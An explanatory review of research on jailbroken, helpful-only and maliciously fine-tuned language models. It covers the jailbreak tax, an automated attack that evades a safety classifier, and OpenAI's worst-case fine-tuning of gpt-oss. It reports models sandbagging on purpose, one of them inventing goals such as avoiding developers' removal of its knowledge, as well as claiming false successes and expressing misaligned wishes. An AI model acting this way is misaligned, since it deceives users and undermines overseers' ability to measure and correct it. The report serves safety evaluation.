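Zhu and colleagues suggest that the trend reflects how well each model can read disguised requests. Most of their attacks disguise the request, so the model has to work out what it says before answering. In transcripts from three of the models, success at this step was closely correlated with getting the answer right (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read disguises that Haiku 4.5 could not. Attacks that did not disguise the request reduced performance by less than 10 percent in every model from Sonnet 4 upwards. Longer attacks generally reduced performance more, as one would expect if reading them takes effort.

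Differences between the attacks may partly explain why Nikolić and colleagues saw no benefit from model size. The attacks in the Anthropic study follow fixed templates that keep the whole question, so a good enough model can still read it. Some of the most damaging attacks in the earlier study had another AI model reword the request, and if the rewording loses or distorts a fact, no model can recover it. That can't be the full explanation, because one such attack reduced accuracy on the hardest mathematics by more than 40 percent even though the researchers had told the rewording model to leave the question unchanged. The range of ability also differed between the studies. On school mathematics the largest Llama was only 13 percentage points better than the smallest, and all of the Claude models in the newer study are more recent than the Llama models.

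### Tasks that need reasoning

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that need reasoning than on questions of recall. To measure how much each benchmark depends on reasoning, Zhu and colleagues compared each model's accuracy when it answered immediately with its accuracy when it could reason first. Reasoning added 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and only 1 on WMDP Bio. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8 percent on GPQA Diamond and 12.0 percent on WMDP Bio. Haiku 4.5 was an exception and lost about the same amount on every benchmark, probably because it often failed to understand the disguised question.

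Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because it rests on five benchmarks that also differ in other ways. Nikolić and colleagues had found that the jailbreak tax was no higher for hard mathematics than for easy mathematics. The two findings are compatible, because even easy mathematics problems need some reasoning, whereas many of the biology questions need almost none.

The cloning problems account for most of the tax that remains in the strongest configuration, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking. The jailbroken model lost 24.5 percent of its accuracy on these problems and an average of only 3.5 percent on the other four benchmarks. Extra thinking raised the intact model's score on the cloning problems by 21 percentage points but the jailbroken model's by about 10, so the attacks removed roughly half of the gain. A model's newest and most demanding skills may be the easiest to disrupt.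 The result could also be partly noise, because the benchmark appears to have only 33 questions (all of the intact models' scores on it are multiples of one thirty-third).

Serious misuse often involves long tasks in which the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. The evidence on these tasks is thin and mixed. For *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote 110 malicious tasks, in areas such as fraud and harassment, that each required an agent to use several tools. They also wrote a harmless version of each task to measure the model's normal ability. They reported that simple jailbreaks left agents coherent and still capable. However, the tools were simulated, and the tasks were deliberately fairly easy. Nikolić and colleagues add that the finding is based on a single jailbreak method.

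Zhu and colleagues found a much larger loss of ability. They gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 30 open-ended biology tasks that required it to use tools and delegate work to other agents. Without a jailbreak, it scored 58.6 percent. Nine attacks lowered that score by an average of 40 percent, to about 35 percent. One attack lowered it by only 1.7 percent and another by 75.6 percent.

Because the model was helpful-only, refusals were unlikely to account for the lost marks. But the 40 percent figure could be too high or too low. The researchers wanted the agent to disguise its work throughout, because a monitor would otherwise have noticed and blocked it. The agent did so in only 28 to 77 percent of its turns, depending on the attack, so full concealment might have lowered its score further. But the researchers had adapted attacks designed for single questions, and an attack designed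 for agents might lower the score less. Zhu and colleagues call the result preliminary.

### How far the small losses can be trusted

Zhu and colleagues prompted each model in ten different ways and reported only the best score for each attack and benchmark. The baseline scores for the intact models are also the best of ten, so the jailbroken models did not get more tries. The method is a reasonable imitation of an attacker who experiments with wording, since no single way of prompting was best more than about a fifth of the time. But it assumes that the attacker can tell which prompt works best. On a harmful task with no answer key, an attacker would have to find that out by practising on harmless questions.

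The two main studies treat refusals differently. Nikolić and colleagues calculated the tax only on questions that the jailbroken model answered. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on all the questions, so any refusal or unreadable answer lowered the score. Their method would tend to produce a larger tax from the same answers, which makes the small losses they found more striking.

Multiple-choice scoring, by contrast, understates the loss, because a model that can no longer work out the answer can still guess. WMDP Bio offers four answers to each question, so a model that knows nothing would score roughly 25 percent. Measured from that baseline, Haiku 4.5 lost 47 percent of its ability on the benchmark instead of 33 percent. The loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking rises only from 2.3 to 3.2 percent. The headline figures therefore understate the weak models' losses, and the trend towards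 smaller losses in stronger models is, if anything, steeper.

A more serious weakness is that the experiments use harmless questions in place of harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues state their assumption that the tax is the same for both. Nothing about an ordinary biology question would make a model withhold information, but a jailbroken model might still leave out details or soften its advice when it answers a dangerous one. That would make it less useful to an attacker without lowering any of these scores. Choosing the right answer from four options is also much easier than writing a procedure that works. For both reasons, the experiments could understate how much performance a jailbroken model loses.

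All the evidence for a shrinking jailbreak tax comes from one company, Anthropic, testing its own models. Commercial interest probably didn't produce the result, since a shrinking tax deprives Anthropic of a reassuring argument about its own products. Outsiders would have trouble repeating the work exactly, because Anthropic withholds the full text of the attacks, for good reason, and has not released the helpful-only model used for the agent tasks. Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold for other companies' models and for later ones. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, but nobody seems to have published a replication on those or on another company's models.

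### Why safety cases should not rely on the tax

Zhu and colleagues advise developers against including the jailbreak tax in a safety case. A developer who did so would argue that the unrestricted model is dangerous, but that attackers can reach it only through a jailbreak, which impairs it too much for it to be of much use.

One reason is the trend. If the danger begins at a score of 50 percent, the weaker of the two invented models, which scores 60 percent intact and 40 percent jailbroken, seems to be protected by the tax. The strong one is far above the line, at 83 percent jailbroken. A developer that applied the weak model's discount of 33.1 percent to the strong model would predict a jailbroken score of about 60 percent. That is still above the danger line, but if the line were at 70 percent, the developer would wrongly conclude that the strong model was safe.

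The other reason is that attackers use whichever attack works, not the average one. Zhu and colleagues sent 25 harmful biology requests through each attack and recorded how often Anthropic's current classifier failed to block the exchange. Most attacks almost never got through. Some of the complicated ones got through in 52 to 92 percent of cases, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third. An automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking got through in 92 to 100 percent of cases and reduced the model's ability by less than 5 percent. With Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the loss was 2 percent.

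Zhu and colleagues compared 135 variants of the same attack and found practically no correlation between how well a variant evaded the classifier and how much it reduced accuracy. They ran this comparison only on Sonnet 4.5 with one benchmark, and they measured evasion by whether the classifier blocked an exchange, not by whether the answer would have helped anyone. Still, a single effective attack that barely reduces accuracy is enough to defeat a safety case that relies on jailbreaks making the model less capable, even if the other 27 attacks reduce accuracy a lot.

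For question answering, then, an unrestricted model's score is the upper limit that the bounding argument claims, and it also closely predicts what a skilled attacker would get from a strong jailbroken model. On a test of laboratory protocols, one of the five benchmarks, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking averaged 66.7 percent when jailbroken, the same as its baseline. The prediction is less precise for long tasks, and a developer might reasonably argue that attackers would get less ability from the model than the developer measured in its tests. Zhu and colleagues would accept such a lower estimate only after tests of the particular model, attack and task.

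Measuring how much ability a jailbroken model keeps on tasks that are actually harmful requires an unrestricted version of the model as a baseline. In a 2025 paper at a major machine-learning conference, Nikolić and colleagues suggested that developers give researchers access to such versions, starting with fields such as cybersecurity, where a test can reliably check whether a harmful task has succeeded.

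## Experiments on how removing refusals changes other behaviour

A helpful-only model may not show how a jailbroken copy of the released model behaves in ways other than refusal, such as whether it deceives its user or underperforms on purpose. A jailbreak changes only the input, while helpful-only training changes the parameters, and training meant to change one habit can change others. Testers often treat a helpful-only model as the released model with its refusals removed.

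The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers, and the model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. Complying with harmful requests is also a narrow kind of bad behaviour, so training a model to comply might have a similar effect.

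### Five models built to comply

The most direct test is *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a 2026 study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes. The researchers examined helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also examined two modified open-weight models, Zhao and Dong's Jinx (a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B) and a copy of Qwen3.5-35B edited to remove its refusals.

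They gave these models Betley and colleagues' eight open questions and the forbidden requests that Souly and colleagues had collected. They also asked the models whether they stood by their harmful answers, role-played users with delusions, told the models to refuse harmful requests, and tested them for sandbagging.

The amount of misalignment varied widely. Jinx often gave extremely misaligned answers, which suggested dangerous or criminal actions, expressed a wish for world domination, and occasionally cited a made-up system instruction to "ignore human laws and values". Helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much more rarely, and most of them expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. The researchers see these wishes as a natural result of training against refusals, but think they could be very dangerous in a highly capable model. The edited Qwen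 also showed some misalignment. The researchers could not explain the differences, because there is no public information on how these models were trained.

Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests, and Opus 4.5 sometimes did. Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret when questioned about a harmful answer they had just given.

Most of the models kept helping with harmful requests even when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. A model whose only principle was to follow instructions would have obeyed the instruction to refuse. Jinx, the edited Qwen, and helpful-only Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5 also supported users who expressed delusions, so learning not to refuse may have made them less likely to question absurd statements.

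The clearest figures concern political censorship. Alibaba's Qwen models have learned to refuse questions on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. In the discussion of the study, one of the researchers reported that the original Qwen3.5-35B refused 21 percent of such questions when it could reason first, and gave the party's view on another 72.5 percent. The version edited to remove refusals refused none and gave the party's view on 96.5 percent. Removing the refusals revealed a bias in the model but would not have helped someone looking for the suppressed information. Helpful-only Opus 4.5, which comes from a different developer, refused none of the questions and gave the party's view on none.

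### Sandbagging by helpful-only Opus 4.5

In the sandbagging test, the models did simple arithmetic after reading that a high score would interfere with a goal set by the system prompt. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the ordinary version. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as often as their ordinary versions, or less often.

The models' written reasoning suggests why. Ordinary Opus 4.5 often identified the situation as a test and rejected the whole setup, while the helpful-only version put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. Part of the difference may therefore come from how readily each version believed the story. *Propensities Please* (2026) reports an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from another developer, that supports this reading. The researchers presented ordinary data-analysis questions as a dangerous-capability test in which a high score would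 be penalised. The model sandbagged on 43 percent of the questions, but often doubted the story and answered honestly. After the researchers trained it on artificial documents designed to make it believe that such tests have real consequences, its doubts almost disappeared and it sandbagged on 96 percent. It never sandbagged without the story, either before or after the training.

The result for Opus 4.5 shows that a model trained never to refuse may still hold back, and in this case the training seems to have made it more likely to do so. The result doesn't show that Anthropic's published scores for helpful-only models are too low, because an ordinary capability test does not give the model a goal that conflicts with a high score.

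### Training models to comply, with a control

To test whether helpful-only training causes these problems, the researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B and Qwen3.5-35B themselves. They first trained the models on examples of compliance with harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They included mathematics problems to preserve general ability.

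Most of the same problems appeared. Haiku and the Qwen models showed some misalignment, which generally increased as training went on. Haiku's misalignment was mostly subtle, such as wishing for greater capabilities. The models very often expressed regret about their harmful answers, agreed too readily with users and ignored instructions to refuse. The Qwen models did become less censored, including in Chinese, although all the training was in English.

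For the control, the researchers replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of harmless data. The resulting models still complied with few harmful requests and showed no extreme misalignment, so the content of the examples seems to matter, not just the further training. However, the control covered only training on examples, so it can't show how much the reinforcement learning contributed. The researchers also reported only that extreme misalignment was absent, so the control models may have been mildly misaligned.

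OpenAI had seen a narrower version of the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, about half of the misaligned answers from the helpful-only GPT-4o recommended suicide to a user who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life. Most of the rest were unrequested insults or reckless instructions. OpenAI had trained the model to comply with requests for cruel insults and self-harm instructions, and the behaviour had spread to conversations where nobody had asked for it. Unlike Jinx, the model was not misaligned across the whole range of questions.

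Further training could make this worse. When OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the helpful-only GPT-4o on harmless material written by people, its misalignment score rose to as much as three times the original level, although the bad answers stayed mostly within the same few areas. In a separate experiment, they used reinforcement learning to reward bad advice, and a helpful-only version of o3-mini, a reasoning model, became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version. A tester who fine-tunes a helpful-only model to improve its performance on a dangerous task could therefore unintentionally change its other behaviour.

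### What character training fixed and what it left

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* hypothesizes that the training taught models to stop refusing but didn't give them a consistent character that fitted this behaviour. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a document describing a model that is designed to help with everything and follows a developer's instructions about what to refuse. They trained one group of models on the compliance examples and conversations about the constitution, and a second group on these plus artificial documents based on the constitution.

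Both groups showed less emergent misalignment than the models without character training, but still complied with most of the forbidden requests. They also expressed less regret and were better at following system prompts that told them to refuse, and the Qwen models were less censored. The models that had also learned from documents hardly ever expressed regret about harmful answers. When asked, they said they had no feelings or ethical qualms about those answers.

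The helpful-only models often agreed with delusions, even though their training had included material meant to prevent this. They were also less warm than ordinary models. When a user mentioned a bereavement and then asked about something else, ordinary models nearly always offered sympathy, but many helpful-only models just answered the question. Misalignment and several other problems were worse when the models answered without reasoning first, so the result of a propensity test can depend on whether the model reasons before answering, which the tester might think unimportant.

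The models trained on documents had the most consistent helpful-only character, but they also sandbagged more. They underperformed on the arithmetic test significantly more often than either ordinary models or the study's other helpful-only models, with or without an assigned goal. When the system prompt gave them no goal, they occasionally made one up, such as getting deployed or keeping developers from removing their knowledge. This sandbagging is probably the most troubling side effect in the study for someone who wants to measure dangerous capabilities.

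A model can also seem well behaved because a test does not trigger its misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined versions of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with a method meant to prevent emergent misalignment. Earlier work had found that the method worked in standard tests, but that a system prompt telling the model it writes insecure code could bring the misalignment back. In the new experiment, even system prompts that mentioned neither insecure code nor malice brought it back. These prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

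Harmful requests are themselves a likely trigger for misalignment in a helpful-only model, and a dangerous-capability test consists largely of such requests. The researchers therefore had their models answer forbidden requests before asking them about seeking power. Misalignment rose slightly in the document-trained models but stayed far below the level of the other helpful-only models. An informal search for other triggers found none that worked consistently, but it can't rule them out.

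### Insecure code compared with harmful compliance

Betley and colleagues had already tested whether emergent misalignment was the same as no longer refusing. They compared the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code with versions fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, which they called jailbroken. The jailbroken versions accepted many harmful requests that the insecure-code model refused, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

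They also trained a model on the same kind of insecure code, but with users saying they needed it for a computer security class. This did not cause emergent misalignment. The effect therefore seems to depend more on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions than on how harmful the content is. Training on compliance with harmful requests may have caused less misalignment because a user who asks for harmful help is not being deceived.

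Other researchers have reproduced the insecure-code effect, though not in every model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after training on insecure code in all four model families tested, two from OpenAI and two from Alibaba. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a model trained on insecure code got worse on all six benchmarks, with the largest change, 23.1 percentage points, in deception. But the paper also cites earlier work that found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code. It reports that models that started out better aligned tended to lose more alignment (r = −0.60), though this may only mean that those models are more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

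Betley and colleagues' comparison suggests that helpful-only models should be fairly safe stand-ins for the released ones, but the later helpful-only study found misalignment in several of them. Both findings could hold if the amount of misalignment depends on how the training examples comply. Some evidence supports this. Researchers in the later study trained Qwen3-30B on three different models' answers to the same harmful requests, and the amount of emergent misalignment depended on which model had written the answers. They describe these experiments as cursory and draw no conclusion about the cause.

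In a comment on *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a reader described a week of similar experiments. Training on examples that complied in a neutral tone caused much less misalignment than training on openly obedient or enthusiastic ones. The reader was surprised that it made no further difference to mix examples of compliance with extreme requests, such as those about torture or genocide, into examples of more everyday harm. These results are informal, and the reader gave no figures. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, an online post, also found that style can matter, since training on swearing was enough to cause a form of misalignment.

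If style does have this effect, two developers could train helpful-only models on the same harmful requests and get quite different behaviour. Anyone comparing the models' propensity results would need to see the wording of the example answers, which developers do not normally publish.

### Side effects of different ways of removing refusals

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, used three methods to remove refusals from two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: fine-tuning on harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, and editing the parameters. All three produced nearly the maximum scores for harmful compliance, but the side effects differed. The table shows two of these side effects: how truthfully the models answered questions about common misconceptions, and how often they accepted a false premise by giving information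 about things that do not exist.

| Version | Truthfulness, Qwen | Truthfulness, Llama | False premises accepted, Qwen | False premises accepted, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.9% | 55.0% | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 45.9% | 41.4% | 96.8% | 98.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.0% | 45.0% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Edited | 60.2% | 50.8% | 75.5% | 12.5% |

The versions trained by reinforcement learning also claimed to have taken actions they could not take. This could mislead someone testing a model as an agent, because an invented success can look like a real one. Briefly training Llama further to admit such limits cut its acceptance of false premises from 97 to 2 percent and left it almost as willing to do harm as before. The false claims were therefore a side effect of the training and not essential to compliance.

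The models also differed in whether they still recognised harm. Those trained with reinforcement learning rated harmful requests as violating policy about as strongly as the original models did, even though they complied with the same requests. Those fine-tuned on examples largely lost the ability to make these judgments. In a related result, *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found that internal signals linked to guilt and desperation in its Qwen3-30B models were stronger during harmful answers than during harmless ones.

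Kabir and Tiganj then told the models to reflect on safety before answering. On their five-point harmfulness scale, the Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning fell from 5.0 to 1.0, the lowest possible score, while the Qwen model fine-tuned on examples fell only from 4.8 to 4.1. Kabir and Tiganj conclude that models fine-tuned on examples hardly respond to the instruction, but their Llama results don't fit this. The fine-tuned Llama fell from 4.9 to 2.5, slightly below the 2.7 of the Llama trained with reinforcement learning. They also used only one training run per method and did not fully match the amount of training, so the differences in scores may not be due entirely to the methods.

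*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026), a study of six models, also found that fine-tuning has larger side effects than editing. Fine-tuning away refusals raised the share of summaries with factual errors by an average of 41.2 percentage points, while editing lowered it by 1.7. On general tests of helpfulness, the fine-tuned models lost 13.4 percent of their performance and the edited ones 2.2 percent.

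The reader who experimented with compliance styles thought that editing gives testers something close to the original model without its refusals, having found that edited models kept their original propensities but still sometimes refused. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this idea with a task that no model had a reason to refuse. Original and edited versions of two models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, played a fund's research director and predicted whether each of 60 Warsaw-listed shares would rise or fall in the following week. They made 21,600 decisions over 18 weeks of market data.

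The original models never refused, so any difference had to be a side effect of the editing. Edited Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. None of the models had any real skill at predicting the market. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemma's average stated confidence fell by 0.008 after the edit, while Qwen's rose by 0.109. A tester could not correct for such effects by applying the same adjustment to every edited model.

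Fafuła concludes that an edited model is "not the base model minus refusals". Fafuła is an independent researcher, and the evidence is a draft about one unusual task. The data clearly confirmed only one of three advance predictions, the greater optimism. A loss of ability does not easily explain that optimism, since the edited Qwen followed the instructions exactly as well as the original. Fafuła also had to discard a complete set of results because the edited Gemma came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions. Testers who download a ready-made model without refusals may run into the same problem and mistake its effects for those of removing refusals.

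### Predicting how a jailbroken model will behave

One version of a model can predict another version's capabilities well but its propensities poorly. Kabir and Tiganj's Qwen scored 35.4 percent on graduate-level science questions before reinforcement learning and 35.9 percent after it, so a tester could have used either version to measure scientific knowledge. But the share of false premises it accepted rose from 60.8 to 98.8 percent, so the two versions would have led to different conclusions about honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025) similarly finds that a model's general capability is a weak predictor of how safely it behaves under pressure, so testers cannot infer propensity from a capability score.

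Capability results from helpful-only models still need checks for leftover refusals, invented successes and sandbagging. Propensity results from these models could overstate or understate the danger from a jailbroken model. Jinx's talk of world domination may come from its helpful-only training, in which case it would exaggerate the danger from a jailbroken Qwen3-32B. A helpful-only model with character training might make a jailbroken model look safer than it is, because the jailbroken model would not have had that training. A jailbreak may also change a model's character. In OpenAI's experiments, reasoning models that had become misaligned sometimes mentioned adopting another persona, and one of the personas they named comes from a well-known jailbreak. This suggests that a jailbreak that works by giving the model a role to play could also cause other bad behaviour, but the experiments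 did not test that.

These errors may not matter much for deliberate misuse, because the attacker supplies the bad intentions. They matter more when the model works for long periods on its own and could deceive its user or do harm that nobody asked for. They also matter within AI companies. The helpful-only study points out that developers may want helpful-only models for sensitive research, such as training new models with different values, because an ordinary model might resist. A misaligned helpful-only model would then be dangerous in itself, regardless of what it showed about jailbreaks.

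Researchers would have to give the same propensity tests to the released, jailbroken and helpful-only versions of a single model to determine how well one version's behaviour predicts another's. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The helpful-only study did not include a model jailbroken through its input. The "jailbroken" models in Betley and colleagues' experiment were fine-tuned, so they are closer to helpful-only models than to a released model under attack. Kabir and Tiganj came closest by testing four versions of the same model, but they also left out jailbreaks through the input and did not test for sandbagging or power-seeking.

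A jailbreak is part of the text that the model reads, so its wording alone could change the answers to a propensity test. Researchers running this experiment would have to try several jailbreaks to separate the effect of one wording from the effect of getting past refusals. They would also need a copy of the model fine-tuned on harmless data, as in the helpful-only study, to show how much further training of any kind changes its behaviour. Outsiders could do all of this with an open-weight model, but for a large commercial model they would need the developer to give them access to the helpful-only version.

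## Open-weight models: worst-case fine-tuning and public use

Outsiders can run experiments like these on an open-weight model without anyone's permission. People who want to misuse the model can also do so freely, and the developer cannot recall it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. When an update in April 2025 left GPT-4o excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not roll back gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that was an open-weight model, published in August 2025 and downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

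### Judging a model by what others could make of it

Refusal training is usually the only safeguard on a downloaded model, and further training can undo it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore want developers to assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could fine-tune it to do. How the model behaves at release matters much less. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models, produced the framework jointly.

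Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse a model into ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download without knowing how it was made. A test that imitated only an amateur would miss this. Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger threshold should be lower for open-weight models, so an ability that is tolerable behind an API may be too dangerous in a model that anyone can download.

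A capable attacker might do more than remove a model's refusals. In the formula from *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compliance × accuracy, removing refusals raises only compliance. Malicious fine-tuning also tries to raise accuracy by training the model in the dangerous field and teaching it to use tools there.

Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer did adversarial fine-tuning before release and published the results.

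### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this work, which they did on the larger model, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, access to specialist data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used the reinforcement learning methods that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

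They first cut the model's refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialist material, and another for cybersecurity.

The researchers compared the results with those of one closed model and three open-weight models. The closed model was o3, a commercial OpenAI reasoning model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Following the bounding argument, the researchers used a helpful-only o3 as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the commercial version. The open-weight models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers.

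Most of the scores appear only in charts, but the text of the paper and of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives how the models ranked and the figures for human experts. The table shows how the biology-trained version performed.

| Test | Expert score | Against experts | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
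| Multiple-choice questions on knowledge that comes from laboratory experience | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Between the two | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

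On the written questions, gpt-oss scored zero when released because it refused to answer, but after further training it beat the experts. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so the extra biology training seems to have helped less than one might expect from the attacker's budget. The researchers aimed part of that training at the model's weakest skill, finding errors in protocols, but the model still fell short of the experts at that task.

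The trained model stayed below o3 on OpenAI's own tests taken together, but on four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, Wallace and colleagues found the two about level. OpenAI says SecureBio's assessment placed gpt-oss below o3 in overall reliability and depth, but that assessment also included agent tasks and manual red-teaming. The paper and the model card also differ on the multiple-choice test, where o3 ranks first in the model card. This may be partly because the paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card used the released one.

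Training for cybersecurity had much less effect. The models were tested on hacking challenges written for professionals, which require breaking into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. Neither model completed any of five simulated attacks on a computer network without help. The original had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not uncover any hidden ability. Most of its failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early, which training in hacking did little to correct.

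Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimate that an attacker who let the model try each professional challenge 367 times would solve 75 percent of them. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field even after this training. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release the model. In the abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* listed for the ICLR 2026 conference, they replace this with the more cautious statement that they believe the "net new harm" from the release is limited.

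The training may not have brought out everything the model could do. The dataset was fairly small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the tools were basic. Wallace and colleagues also point out that many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, and reinforcement learning is not the best way to add knowledge. An attacker could train the model on the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

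OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of material from several biological datasets in gpt-oss's training, but not in the training of o4-mini, a commercial model of similar general ability. After both models' refusals were removed, they did about equally well in biology. The filtering had therefore made little difference, which suggests that restoring the material would not quickly improve gpt-oss's performance. Casper and colleagues cite other experiments in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats, and they think the outcome depends on the details of the method. Even a model that lacks the knowledge can answer if a user supplies a textbook or paper that contains it.

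### METR's review of the method

Before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. METR saw an early draft of the paper with preliminary results for o4-mini, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. The reviewers then met with the researchers for what OpenAI describes as a one-hour question session.

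METR could recommend additional tests or better ways of eliciting dangerous abilities, provided OpenAI could act on the advice within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model as a whole or the decision to release it. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

Several changes concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time on which o3 had not already beaten the experts. ProtocolQA therefore looked decisive for whether a model would count as High. An earlier version had overstated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. OpenAI also added training material that resembled the test more closely, which made lack of practice a less likely explanation for gpt-oss's later failure. On METR's advice, the paper also specified the imagined attacker's resources, showed whether more attempts improved the scores, and separated the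 effect of removing refusals from that of the other training.

METR counts five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented. Of all 17 recommendations, OpenAI reports that it adopted nine, while METR's table adds up to eight. OpenAI turned down some of its reviewers' recommendations, including one to use a stronger method, in every test, of choosing among several attempts. OpenAI expected little further gain from it.

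The sixth urgent recommendation was that OpenAI publish clear criteria for calling a model High, with reasons. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgment. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI mentioned preset thresholds for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning or the procedure. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's tests, but not how far either model was from High. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold. If that is right, a model that matched o3 on SecureBio's tests was not far below the threshold either.

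METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It reports one material edit, which removed a reference to an earlier draft, and says its conclusions did not change. It also describes a case outside the review's scope, in which a biology start-up with more money than the imagined attacker might heavily retrain gpt-oss for legitimate work and publish the resulting model, which somebody else could then build on.

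### Marginal risk, and how the comparison ages

OpenAI gave two reasons for thinking the release acceptable. The first was absolute, that the model stayed below High. The second was that it added little to what people could already download. The extra danger from one more model, given everything already available, is its marginal risk. If T is again the best success rate that testers can reach with an unrestricted model, a rough measure is

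marginal capability = T(new model) − T(best model already public)

A fair comparison would apply the same malicious fine-tuning to gpt-oss and the Chinese models. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss because they lacked the capacity to fine-tune the Chinese models, and they used jailbreaks where those models refused. This makes the contribution of gpt-oss look larger than it was, but they still found it small. The measure leaves out other things that matter to an attacker, including how easy a model is to retrain and how often it hallucinates.

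The marginal risk of gpt-oss fell during the study because other developers released stronger models. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than an unmodified R1. After Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI tested them itself and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss on questions relevant to biological risk.

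A developer can't safely rely on this reasoning release after release. Suppose the best public model scores 50 on some dangerous task, the danger begins at 70, and each new model adds 3 points, too little to distinguish from noise. The seventh release brings the score to 71, yet all seven developers could have shown truthfully that their model added almost nothing. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should look at absolute risk too. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the threshold should change because of the accumulated increase.

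The absolute finding also becomes less reliable over time, because OpenAI measured what gpt-oss could do with the tools and training methods of mid-2025, and people can now use later ones on the same model. A worse result today could only serve as a warning, since OpenAI cannot recall the released weights.

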